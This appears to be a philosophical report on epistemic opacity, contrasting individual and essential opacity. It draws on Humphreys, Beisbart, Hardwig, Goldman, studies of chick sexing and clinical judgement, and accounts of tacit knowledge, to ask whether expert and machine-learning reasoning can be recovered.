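# Individual and essential epistemic opacity in human experts and machine learning models

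## What is epistemic opacity, and when is it essential?

A process is epistemically opaque to a particular person when that person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its result. A patient given a prescription is often in this position, and so is a physicist reading the output of a large computer simulation.

Philosophers distinguish opacity that a person could overcome, by studying or by asking someone who has studied, from opacity that no human could overcome. The distinction matters because most people already rely on specialists whose reasoning they cannot follow, and a common argument holds that relying on an opaque machine is no worse. The two kinds of reliance may differ if a specialist's reasoning is opaque only to outsiders but a machine's is opaque to everyone.

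### Humphreys's definitions

The term "epistemic opacity" comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. A simulation is a program that calculates, step by step, how a model of some system changes over time. Scientists use simulations mostly when they cannot solve the model's equations by hand. Paul Humphreys's *Extending Ourselves* (2004) gave such methods their first systematic philosophical treatment. Humphreys noticed that the people who run a simulation see its inputs and outputs but very little of what happens in between. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) traces the idea to his remark that "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification".

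The 2004 book had one word for this. Five years later two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, argued that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems, and Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied with two definitions, a weaker and a stronger:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not, at t, know every epistemically relevant element of it.
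- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X when it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know every such element.

Humphreys held that most processes in computational science meet the stronger definition. The calculations are too fast and intricate for any person or group to repeat or follow in practice.

Opacity is relative to an agent, so the same process can be opaque to a nurse and transparent to a pharmacist. People also call processes opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests that they then mean opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability.

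Only the weaker definition refers to a particular time, since a student may find a proof opaque on Monday and understand it by Friday. The stronger definition doesn't mention time, because X's nature is supposed to stay fixed, but time still matters to it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes a passage from Humphreys's 2004 book that imagines slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step. The process would then become transparent, and Humphreys concluded that the need for speed is the root cause of the opacity. If a machine performs a billion operations in a second, a person checking one operation per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to go through them. A check that ends long after a patient has been treated is of little use. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities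 of LLMs*, accordingly includes time in the definition by requiring that the person responsible for a decision be able to survey the steps in a timely manner.

Humphreys let what counts as an "epistemically relevant element" vary with the kind of process. He gave the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader counts as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to mention. Beisbart sees a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into a few large units, such as the state of the model at each date, the units are plainly relevant, but a scientist can know their results by looking at the output. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The simulation is opaque only if it has very many elements and all of them are relevant, and Humphreys did not show this.

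In Humphreys's definition, "impossible, given the nature of X" means impossible in practice, not logically impossible. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to argue from some future computer that calculates everything in no time. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* reads the phrase similarly: opacity is essential to the extent that an agent has no realistic way past the limits of its actual situation. This reading seems right, but it means that essential opacity need not be permanent. Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require brute calculation, the opacity between model and application would disappear, even though human nature would be the same. Essential opacity therefore belongs to a particular process, and a transparent process may later answer the same question.

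### Who could know every element?

Much of the confusion about opacity comes from conflating three claims that differ in the order of "someone" and "every". Here, K(x, e) means "person x knows element e", and ◇ means "it is humanly possible that".

- Someone could know every element: ∃x ◇∀e K(x, e).
- Every element could have someone who knows it, though perhaps never the same person: ◇∀e ∃x K(x, e).
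- Even all people together could not cover every element: ¬◇∀e ∃x K(x, e).

Suppose three different methods give the same answer to how much of a medicine a child who weighs 20 kilograms should receive.

A doctor looks up the recommended rate, 15 milligrams per kilogram, multiplies it by a child's weight, and orders 300 milligrams. The child's father may have no idea where the number came from. A colleague can check the dose in a minute, because one person can grasp every relevant element: the weight, the rate, the multiplication, and whether anything about this child, such as kidney disease, calls for a lower dose.

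Now suppose that the hospital gets its figure of 300 milligrams from a simulation of how the drug spreads through the body, and that forty people built it. The pharmacologists can defend the equations for the liver, the numerical analysts the method of solving them, and the programmers the code. Together they can defend every part, though none of them can defend the whole. This is a collective survey. Whatever its value, it covers only the design of the simulation. Running the program may take billions of elementary calculations. Any one of them is easy to check, but all forty people working together could not check them all.

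On the third route, the hospital feeds the child's age, weight and blood values into a trained network, which outputs 300. Nobody wrote a rate per kilogram or an equation for the liver into this program. Its engineers can list every number it contains, but they cannot tell what most of those numbers contribute to the answer. Researchers dispute whether that inability is permanent. If it is, more time would not fix it.

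So a process can be essentially opaque in two ways. It may contain a relevant element that no human can know, or each element may be knowable but there may be too many for anyone to know them all. One unknowable relevant element is enough, because essential opacity means that no human can know *all* the relevant elements. Beisbart's paraphrase, "all relevant elements cannot be known", is easy to misread as the much stronger claim that people can know none of them.

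Humphreys defines essential opacity relative to a single agent, X, so a design too large for anyone to master in a lifetime is essentially opaque to each of the forty builders, even if they understand all of it between them. His remark that no *group* of humans can follow a simulation is a stronger claim. Dividing the work also doesn't always prevent one person from understanding the whole. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recalls the human "computers" who produced mathematical tables for the French revolutionary government under Gaspard de Prony. Each worked through a small step without needing to understand the rest, so the tables were opaque to them, but the master mathematician in charge could, in principle, survey the entire process.

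Writers after Humphreys have used different names for opacity that can be overcome. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls it "ordinary" and "accidental" opacity, which an agent can remedy by learning. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls it "weak", and Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, contrast "contingent" with "fundamental" opacity. This report uses the term *individual opacity*, which is not Humphreys's own, for opacity to a particular person that another human could overcome. The father's position is a clear example. The report keeps Humphreys's term *essential opacity* for opacity that no human can overcome because of the limits of human minds.

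### Deep networks and language models

A deep network is a program made of many layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a connection strength called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total after a small adjustment, such as turning negative totals into zero. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers between them are called "hidden". Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives the usual convention that a network with more than one hidden layer counts as deep.

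Training sets a network's weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. A network with a single weight, w, shows how this works. It predicts a dose in milligrams by multiplying w by a child's body weight in kilograms, and w starts at 10. For a child of 20 kilograms it predicts 200 milligrams, but the training example gives 300 as the right answer. The training program computes which direction of change in w would reduce the squared error and moves w a little that way. With a suitable step size, w goes to 14, then 14.8, then 14.96, approaching 15. Large networks have billions of weights and train on enormous numbers of examples, but the procedure is basically the same. The program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats.

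A language model is a deep network that developers train to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the weights until the network assigns high probability to the token that comes next. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Further training, for example on people's ratings of answers or on problems with checkable solutions, makes the generated text more useful as a reply. If such a model recommends 300 milligrams and adds a paragraph of reasons, it generates both the recommendation and the reasons in this way, one token at a time.

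Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and rerun each multiplication. This makes the model transparent in one sense, but it doesn't explain what the weights do. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as "structurally transparent" while their inner workings still elude understanding. In the single-weight network, the weight settles at 15, and a pharmacist who sees it recognises the recommended rate per kilogram. In a network with billions of weights, whatever corresponds to that rate, if anything does, may be spread across a great many of them, with no label to show where.

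Doboszewski and Elder summarise the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three things a person may want to know about an algorithm: how it functions as a whole, how programmers realised it in code, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, with which hardware and data. Open weights help a good deal with the code and the run, but one still has to work out how the algorithm functions as a whole.

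The training is also hard to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", which concerns the function a network ends up computing, from "learning opacity", which concerns the process that produced that function. Both the function and the process are hard to explain for a large network but easy to explain for the toy network. Its output is 300 because 15 times 20 is 300, and its weight is 15 because the example required it.

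Deep networks differ from the simulations Humphreys began with. The scientists who write a climate simulation choose its equations, so they know that one variable stands for temperature and another for salinity, even if they cannot follow the computation as it runs. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys described networks in 2021 as having "representational opacity", meaning that nobody can tell how the model represents its subject. On his 2004 argument, slowing a simulation down would make it transparent, but an observer of a slowed-down network still would not know what its numbers mean.

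### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* sorts the opacity of machine learning by its source. Doboszewski and Elder summarize the three sources as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

Disclosure can remove opacity that comes from secrecy. Koskinen notes that a bank that turns down a loan may refuse to describe its algorithm simply to protect a trade secret. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder observe that its documentation does not indicate that it would also be too complex to understand. Müller calls such cases "shallow opacity", since the institution could find out the reasons for a decision but the person affected cannot.

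Opacity caused by lack of skill can be overcome by teaching the layperson or by having a specialist interpret the system for them. Either remedy may be far too slow to help a particular patient or defendant, but both are possible because other people have already learned what this person has not. Secrecy and lack of skill both produce individual opacity.

Disclosure and education do not remove the opacity that comes from scale, which also affects the people who built the system and hold its files. On Greif's account of Burrell, mathematical optimisation conflicts with human interpretability, because training selects weights for low error and not for whether a person can read them. Scale is therefore the only one of Burrell's three sources that might make opacity essential. It may not do so, however, because Greif points out that an algorithm becomes more transparent if someone can reduce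 its complexity or model it in a simpler form. In practice the sources occur together, so a hospital that buys a secret dosing network may face all three, and a law that forced the vendor to publish the weights would remove only the secrecy.

Müller's other two terms are easy to confuse with Humphreys's. Müller uses "deep opacity" to mean that no analyst can know in advance what a body of data might reveal to future methods or in combination with other data. This is a limit on foresight about data rather than on following a process. His "standard" opacity, in which the analysts themselves do not know what the system does, is closer to essential opacity. But Müller wavers between contrasting it with opacity that nobody can possibly remove and describing it as a limit on what experts can know even after research.

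### Beisbart's revision

Beisbart thinks that these definitions leave out much of what scientists mean when they call a simulation opaque. One problem is that "knowing" a step could mean knowing that it occurs, what it is for, what goes in and comes out, or whether it is correct. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a fix in 2018. They treat the process as a justification that is opaque to X when X cannot survey all its steps, so that knowing a step means having checked it.

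Beisbart replies with a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows every relevant detail of every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. By Humphreys's standard, and by Durán and Formanek's, nothing is opaque to her. Yet she may still not understand the result. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step without grasping which earlier values brought that about. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different.

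Beisbart therefore bases a new definition on the ordinary meaning of "opacity". He defines a method as opaque to the degree that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. He means scientists who have set up the method, know the model and its implementation, and have just applied the method for the first time.

Beisbart's main example is a climate model that predicted a rise in global sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why it did so is not too hard. A scientist needs the starting conditions, the model's equations, and good evidence that the program solves them accurately enough. Understanding why is much harder, because the scientist must be able to answer questions about nearby cases, such as what the figure would have been under a different treatment of clouds, or which change would have lowered it to 0.32 metres. Scientists can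 rerun the model to find out, but Beisbart cites about four hours of processor time for one simulated month of a low-resolution version. At that rate, one run from 1990 to 2100 takes about 220 days.

The revision makes opacity a matter of degree, as San Pedro also argues it should be, so people can compare methods by how opaque they are. It also makes opacity something that effort can reduce. Beisbart objects to defining opacity as impossibility because nobody could then overcome it. Essential opacity, if it survives at all, becomes the far end of a scale. Doboszewski and Elder's own case fits such a scale. They argue that simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque at present because current understanding of the models is limited, and further work might extend that understanding.

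Beisbart's definition replaces agent X with the average scientist, so it doesn't take account of what the child's father understands. A dose calculation that any doctor can redo is hardly opaque in Beisbart's sense, even if it baffles the father. Describing his position, or asking who is owed an explanation, still requires Humphreys's version, which defines opacity relative to a particular person. "Difficult" is also a looser word than "impossible", and if difficulty includes the cost of computing time, a cheaper processor might seem to make a model less opaque. Beisbart resists that conclusion, but leaves open whether a scientist together with a computer could count as the one who understands.

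For comparing experts with machines, the largest change is that following every step is no longer the test. Susan's case shows that it is not sufficient. Nor is it necessary, since Beisbart allows that a scientist who could reliably say how changes to the model would alter its result would escape the opacity without having checked the billions of underlying calculations. Beisbart means the account to cover scientific methods generally, including machine learning. Applied to a deep network, it would require knowing why the output arose and what would have changed it, but not tracing each multiplication. A doctor who can recite every step behind a dose but cannot say which finding would have led to a different one has not fully met the same requirement.

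## Can anyone recover the reasoning of an expert whom laypeople cannot follow?

The child's father in the dosing example cannot follow the doctor's calculation, but another doctor can check it in a minute. If another specialist can always follow expert reasoning that a layperson finds opaque, as people often assume, then the opacity of experts is individual. That assumption is easy to accept for arithmetic, but less obvious for a radiologist who sees a tumour in a grey smudge, or for any specialist who keeps giving the right answer but cannot say how.

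### Why it is reasonable to defer

The father's position is one of epistemic dependence, which means that he relies on someone else for a belief whose grounds he cannot assess. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended this position against a long philosophical tradition that tells rational people to think for themselves. He imagines a layperson, B, who believes a proposition p because an expert, A, believes it. B may be badly placed in four ways:

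- B has not carried out the inquiry that would supply evidence for p.
- B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps could never become so.
- B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
- B may not even understand that evidence, or how it supports p.

Hardwig holds that B can still be rational in believing p if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B may know, for instance, that A has studied the matter for years. He argues that in a complex culture, other people know far more that bears on B's beliefs than B could ever learn. If being rational required B to possess all the evidence personally, people would become less rational as their culture discovered more, and Hardwig thinks no theory of knowledge should imply that. Someone who tried to check everything alone would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable,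 crude, untested".

B may raise an objection, but only people with A's training can judge whether it is any good, so B may have to accept that the objection fails even while still finding it convincing. Hardwig does allow B to refuse to defer on the grounds that A is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues, and holds that B should suspend belief, if possible, when the best experts disagree.

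Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are evidence about A, not evidence for p. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this, and I think most readers would side with him, because a patient who hears a diagnosis of a heart condition from a good cardiologist has learned something that makes the condition more likely. But the two can still agree about where B's grounds come from. Hardwig points out that a chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who has the evidence.

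### What a novice can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that Hardwig underrates what laypeople can find out. He takes a harder case, in which two experts contradict each other and a novice has to choose between them, and lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
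- appraisals of the two experts by third parties who know the field, including degrees and licences
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

Novices usually cannot judge experts' arguments directly, but they can sometimes learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a well-coached witness can do the same. Novices can often detect bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

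Counting the experts on each side is riskier than it looks, and Goldman uses probabilities to show why. Let H be the claim that a mole is cancerous, and suppose that a dermatologist, X, says that it is. The strength of this evidence is a likelihood ratio: the chance that X would say so if H is true, divided by the chance that X would say so if H is false. If a second dermatologist, Y, agrees, the ratio for both together is

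[P(X says H | H) ÷ P(X says H | not H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, and H) ÷ P(Y says H | X says H, and not H)]

where the upright bar means "given that". Suppose X calls 80 per cent of cancerous moles cancerous, and also 20 per cent of harmless ones. The first bracket is then 4, and a patient who began at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident. If Y signs whatever X writes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 60 per cent of the time, regardless of whether X is right. But if Y examines the mole separately and is as accurate as X, the second bracket is also 4, the total is 16, and the patient's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. Y's agreement is worth something only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

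Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's answer later, even if they could not have worked it out themselves. Only an astronomer can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can see that the car runs again. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others, including people they trained.

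*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later and more pessimistic reply to Goldman, argues that assessing rival experts will not reliably give a novice a better-justified judgement. This worry seems fair when experts disagree, and Goldman himself admits that a juror cannot collect the track records of two expert witnesses. It applies less to ordinary patients, whose doctors mostly agree.

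A novice does not need to follow the expert's reasoning from start to finish to use any of these five kinds of evidence. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, observes that a patient who wanted a doctor's reasoning to be fully transparent would need training much like the doctor's own. This is individual opacity, because other people have completed that training. Ross also extends the case for deferring to experts to opaque machines, which requires further argument.

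### Scientists who depend on scientists

Specialists are themselves laypeople most of the time. Hardwig notes that scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments, and that most footnotes are appeals to authority. *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (Wagenknecht, 2014) draws on field observation to distinguish two ways scientists depend on one another. A scientist depends *opaquely* on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work and to assess it in depth. Her dependence is *translucent* if she has that expertise but still leaves the work to the colleague.

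According to Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, when scientists rely on a colleague for work they could do themselves, the reason is usually time. For example, a biologist who could have run an assay herself lets a colleague run it, then looks at the resulting image and forms her own view of what it shows. She doesn't have to trust the colleague's opinion, but she does have to assume that the colleague ran the assay properly, since a botched experiment can produce a clean image. Jebeile therefore calls the dependence translucent rather than transparent.

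Many cases lie between the two extremes. Wagenknecht studied a molecular biology laboratory and a planetary science group. In such a group, a physicist who has learned some chemistry from a colleague can judge only part of that colleague's work.

Wagenknecht's opaque dependence is a form of individual opacity, because it is a relation between one scientist and one colleague and disappears when a second specialist takes the scientist's place. According to Koskinen, scientists are supposed to document their research so that other experts can check it if the need arises. She adds that documentation matters all the more because researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, since nobody is aware of every background assumption that their work rests on.

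### What peers do for the layperson

A peer here is another specialist trained to assess the same kind of judgement. The claim that peers can check an expert could mean any of three things. Suppose a cardiologist diagnoses a heart condition. A colleague might assess the reasons for the diagnosis by judging whether the traces and notes support it. A licensing board might certify the cardiologist as competent without looking at this patient. Or another cardiologist might examine the patient without seeing the notes and independently reach the same diagnosis.

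On Hardwig's account, the patient needs only good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons for the diagnosis. A licence or an independent second opinion can provide the patient's reasons. Nobody reviews the reasoning behind most diagnoses, and patients are not irrational to accept them. So the patient can be justified in accepting this diagnosis even if no peer has assessed the cardiologist's reasoning.

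Somebody may still need to assess experts' reasons, because credentials and agreement alone don't show that experts are right. Astrologers train apprentices, award diplomas, and agree about a horoscope because they use the same tables. Their diplomas and agreement are worthless as evidence about the future, because nothing ties either to the truth. A medical licence is better evidence only if somebody has at some point compared doctors' verdicts with what happened to the patients, or assessed doctors' reasons and found them good.

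How well laypeople can judge an expert by results varies by trade. A car mechanic's success shows within the hour. A surgeon who removes a gland that might never have caused trouble will not find out whether the operation was necessary, and a judge who refuses bail will not find out whether the defendant would have behaved well. When the track record is this thin, the layperson's trust depends much more on *recoverable reasoning*, reasoning that some human could reconstruct and assess step by step. Hardwig relies on this when he says that bias matters less among peers than between expert and layperson, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments, while a layperson can only accept or refuse them.

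### Chick sexing

Expert chick sexers struggle to explain how they tell male chicks from female ones, though anyone can check whether they were right. Egg producers want to discard male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences such as the comb appear only about a month after hatching. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day by looking at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent.

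Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers, whose best performance averaged 99.4 per cent accuracy at 960 birds an hour. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers one cent for each bird they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right 97 per cent of the time would lose eight cents on every hundred birds. The hatchery's owner could run this scheme without knowing how sexers decide.

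Chicken sexers' own accounts are not much help in recovering their reasoning. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) reports that in many cases they say they have no idea how they determine a chick's sex, and quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Philosophers have been fond of the example because it looks like knowledge without reasons.

To find the reasons, Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on a set of photographs. They then compared the circled areas and noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this difference.

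To test the rule, they asked 36 people who knew nothing about chicks to judge the sex of the chicks in 18 photographs, half of them of males. Half of these people then spent about a minute reading a one-page instruction sheet. It explained where to find the bump and described the male's as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and the female's as flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. All 36 then judged the photographs again in a new order. The five professionals also judged them.

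| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected score if each type appeared as often as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who received no instruction did not improve. They scored 59.0 per cent the first time and 54.1 per cent the second.

After instruction, the novices found the same chicks difficult as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the photographs rose from .21 to .82. When Biederman and Shiffrar randomly split the five professionals into two groups, those groups' scores correlated at only .57, probably more because there were so few professionals than because they really disagreed.

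This result doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, with which they can vary the pressure of their fingers and watch the bump change shape. They also needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy in the hatchery, and several more years to learn the rare types, which the sheet doesn't cover. The study also had a design weakness, because all the instructed novices came from one university and all the uninstructed ones from another. However, the groups' first scores were similar, so this is unlikely to explain the result.

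The correlation of .82 also does not prove that professionals use the convexity rule. In one photograph, the angle made a female's concave bump look convex, and all five professionals called the bird male. Such a picture would mislead anyone who relied on the bump's appearance, however they used that information.

Still, the study shows that much of the opacity was individual. Two outsiders looked at what the expert was looking at and found a cue that they could write down, teach and test. The skill was also easier to put into words than its reputation suggested. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the five could remember seeing a diagram during training.

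### Predicting a verdict and recovering its reasons

Psychologists have also tried to get at experts' reasoning without asking the experts anything. In judgement analysis, a researcher collects many of an expert's verdicts, together with the information the expert had in each case, and looks for a formula that reproduces them. The simplest kind is a linear model:

verdict = w₁ × (first item) + w₂ × (second item) + … + a constant

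A statistical procedure chooses the weights that bring the formula's answers as close as possible to the expert's.

Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) is the best-known example. Twenty-nine clinicians looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and judged how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then compared both clinician and model with those diagnoses. The clinicians' judgements correlated with the diagnoses at .28 on average, while the models did slightly better, at .31.

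The usual explanation is consistency. A tired or distracted clinician may judge the same scores differently from one day to the next, while the model always gives the same answer. The model is therefore not a faithful copy of what the clinician did, because it leaves out the lapses and any good idea the clinician had about an unusual patient.

When Paul Hoffman introduced such models to the study of clinical judgement in 1960, he already warned that a formula and a mind can produce the same verdicts by different processes. He called the models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

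Suppose one doctor diagnoses infection from fever alone and another from the white blood cell count alone. If fever and cell count rise and fall together in every patient on the ward, the doctors will give identical diagnoses, and the same formula will fit both perfectly. But they will disagree about a patient who has no fever and whose cell count is high because of steroids rather than infection, and we could not have predicted from the formula which of them would be right. Researchers can reduce this problem by inventing cases in which each item varies independently, as Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer did in 1968 with radiologists who judged whether stomach ulcers were malignant. Even then, many different mental processes could produce the same weighted sum.

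In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed more plainly that a model can be accurate without giving insight into an expert's reasoning. They took Goldberg's data and replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the sign of each weight. The random models' predictions had an average correlation of .30 with the diagnoses, almost as high as the fitted models'. A model can evidently do about as well as the expert using weights that nobody derived from the expert.

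That doesn't make judgement analysis useless for the present question. Beisbart's test for opacity was whether someone can say why a result arose and what would have changed it. A good linear model partly answers the second half: it can tell a patient that a higher score on one scale would probably have tipped this clinician's verdict. It gives no justification for that weight. A peer who wants to assess the clinician's reasons needs to know whether the scale *ought* to count for so much, and for that the peer has to turn to evidence about patients, which a model of the clinician doesn't contain. (Whether the clinicians could have reported their own weights is a separate matter, which psychologists have tested with other experiments.)

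So only part of the clinicians' reasoning has been recovered. I see no sign in these studies that people can't recover the rest, though the studies don't show that it's possible.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that skilled people will always know more than they can state, or, as he put it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". A person recognises a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Polanyi thought this was because we attend *from* the eyes, nose and mouth *to* the face, and lose the whole if we shift our attention to the parts, much as a pianist may stumble if she starts thinking about her fingers.

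He thought that science depends on such knowledge too. Hardwig quotes a passage from Polanyi and Harry Prosch about a layperson who gets to use an observatory to check a claim in astronomy. The layperson would not know how to use the instruments and might well break them. If the layperson got a result that contradicted the astronomers, the sensible conclusion would be that the layperson had made a mistake.

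Polanyi mixes a claim about individual opacity with one about essential opacity. The first is that experts cannot state everything that guides them while they work. This opacity is individual because other people may be able to find out what guides them. Polanyi's own example is riding a bicycle. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Riders follow this rule without knowing it, but a physicist can write it down.

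The other claim is that no knowledge could be wholly explicit, since people need skill to apply any rule. If this makes reasoning opaque, the opacity is essential, but it also affects all reasoning. A doctor who checks the multiplication in a colleague's dose calculation relies on a tacit ability to read numerals, yet nobody would call the calculation opaque for that reason. The claim may well be true, but we can't use it to distinguish the experts we can check from those we can't.

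The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying which tacit knowledge is hard to state and why. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that succeeded from published articles alone. They needed contact with people who had already built the laser, partly because the builders themselves did not know what mattered. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and the first builders had made it short without realising that this was important.

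In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides such cases into three kinds, which he names relational, somatic and collective:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is whatever people happen not to have told each other, because they kept it secret, took it for granted or had not noticed it. The short lead belongs here. The opacity is individual, and telling someone removes it.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Reading the formula for balancing a bicycle doesn't enable anyone to ride. But scientists can describe the process from outside, so it need not be essentially opaque, even if the description is no use to a learner.
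- *Collective* tacit knowledge is what people pick up by living in a society, such as how close to stand to a stranger or when a joke is in bad taste. Collins holds that nobody knows how to put this knowledge into explicit form or build it into a machine. If he is right, it is the best candidate for essential opacity among human skills.

Collective tacit knowledge is an unusual kind of essential opacity, though, because everyone in the group has the knowledge. Native speakers agree that a sentence sounds wrong long before any of them can state the rule, if there is one. Experienced doctors may similarly agree that a patient "looks ill". A peer who shares the skill can repeat the judgement and dispute it, which a layperson can't do, but the peer still can't survey the process behind it. In the terms used above, shared tacit knowledge lets peers reach a verdict independently and certify one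 another, but doesn't by itself let them assess reasons.

### Dreyfus on mastery without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early artificial intelligence, went further than Collins or Polanyi. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that learners pass through five stages, from novice to expert. Novices follow explicit rules: a beginner at chess counts the value of the pieces, and a learner driver changes gear at a set speed. As learners gain experience, they rely less on rules and more on similarity to situations they remember. On this account, experts simply see what to do. If asked for the rules behind their decisions, they are forced back to the level of a beginner and state rules they no longer use.

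The brothers supported this with an experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers read aloud to him at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. He can hardly have been reasoning consciously through the positions while doing the sums.

The builders of early "expert systems", programs meant to reproduce a specialist's skill from rules the specialist supplied, met the same difficulty. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) recounts that researchers in the 1970s often found experts unable to say what rules they used, if any. The paper connects this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's observation in the 1940s that a witty person can distinguish good jokes from bad ones without knowing any recipe for them. Ryle thought that competence usually comes first and that people extract the principles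 later, mainly to teach beginners.

If Dreyfus is right, a master's move has no chain of reasoning behind it for anyone to recover. It came from processes in the master's brain that nobody can currently follow step by step. This looks like essential opacity, or at least like opacity that no peer has ever overcome. Another strong player can explain why Kaplan's move was good by working out what would have followed from the alternatives, but that explanation justifies the move without showing how Kaplan found it.

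But the fact that an expert is not aware of any rules is weak evidence that there are none. Horsey gives the example of fluent readers, who feel that they take in whole words at a glance. In experiments by Guy Van Orden and colleagues, people read a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then answered yes or no to a single word. They often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". That mistake makes sense only if they had turned the letters into sounds, without noticing, before reaching the meaning. Horsey concludes that sexers and birdwatchers also rely on particular cues without being aware of them, even when they seem to recognize the whole at once.

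Dreyfus could still be right despite this evidence, because a system might respond to a thousand cues without combining them by anything we would recognise as a rule. But the evidence does suggest why the builders of expert systems did so badly and Biederman and Shiffrar so well. The builders mostly asked experts to state their rules, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson only where to look and worked out the rule themselves. We don't yet know whether their method would work for a skill with many more cues and no simple difference in shape to find.

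### How often specialists agree

Radiology is a useful test case because radiologists combine book knowledge with a trained eye and second readings are common. In *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (1994), Joann Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists independently read the breast X-rays of the same 150 women, 27 of whom had cancer.

The typical pair of radiologists agreed on 78 per cent of the women. That figure flatters them, because most women in the study were healthy and two readers would often agree by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

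kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median here was 0.47, which researchers conventionally call moderate. The two figures imply that chance would have produced agreement on roughly 58 per cent of the women.

The radiologists differed most in how readily they recommended immediate further tests, such as a biopsy or more scans. Individual radiologists recommended them for between 74 and 96 per cent of women with cancer, and for between 11 and 65 per cent of women without it.

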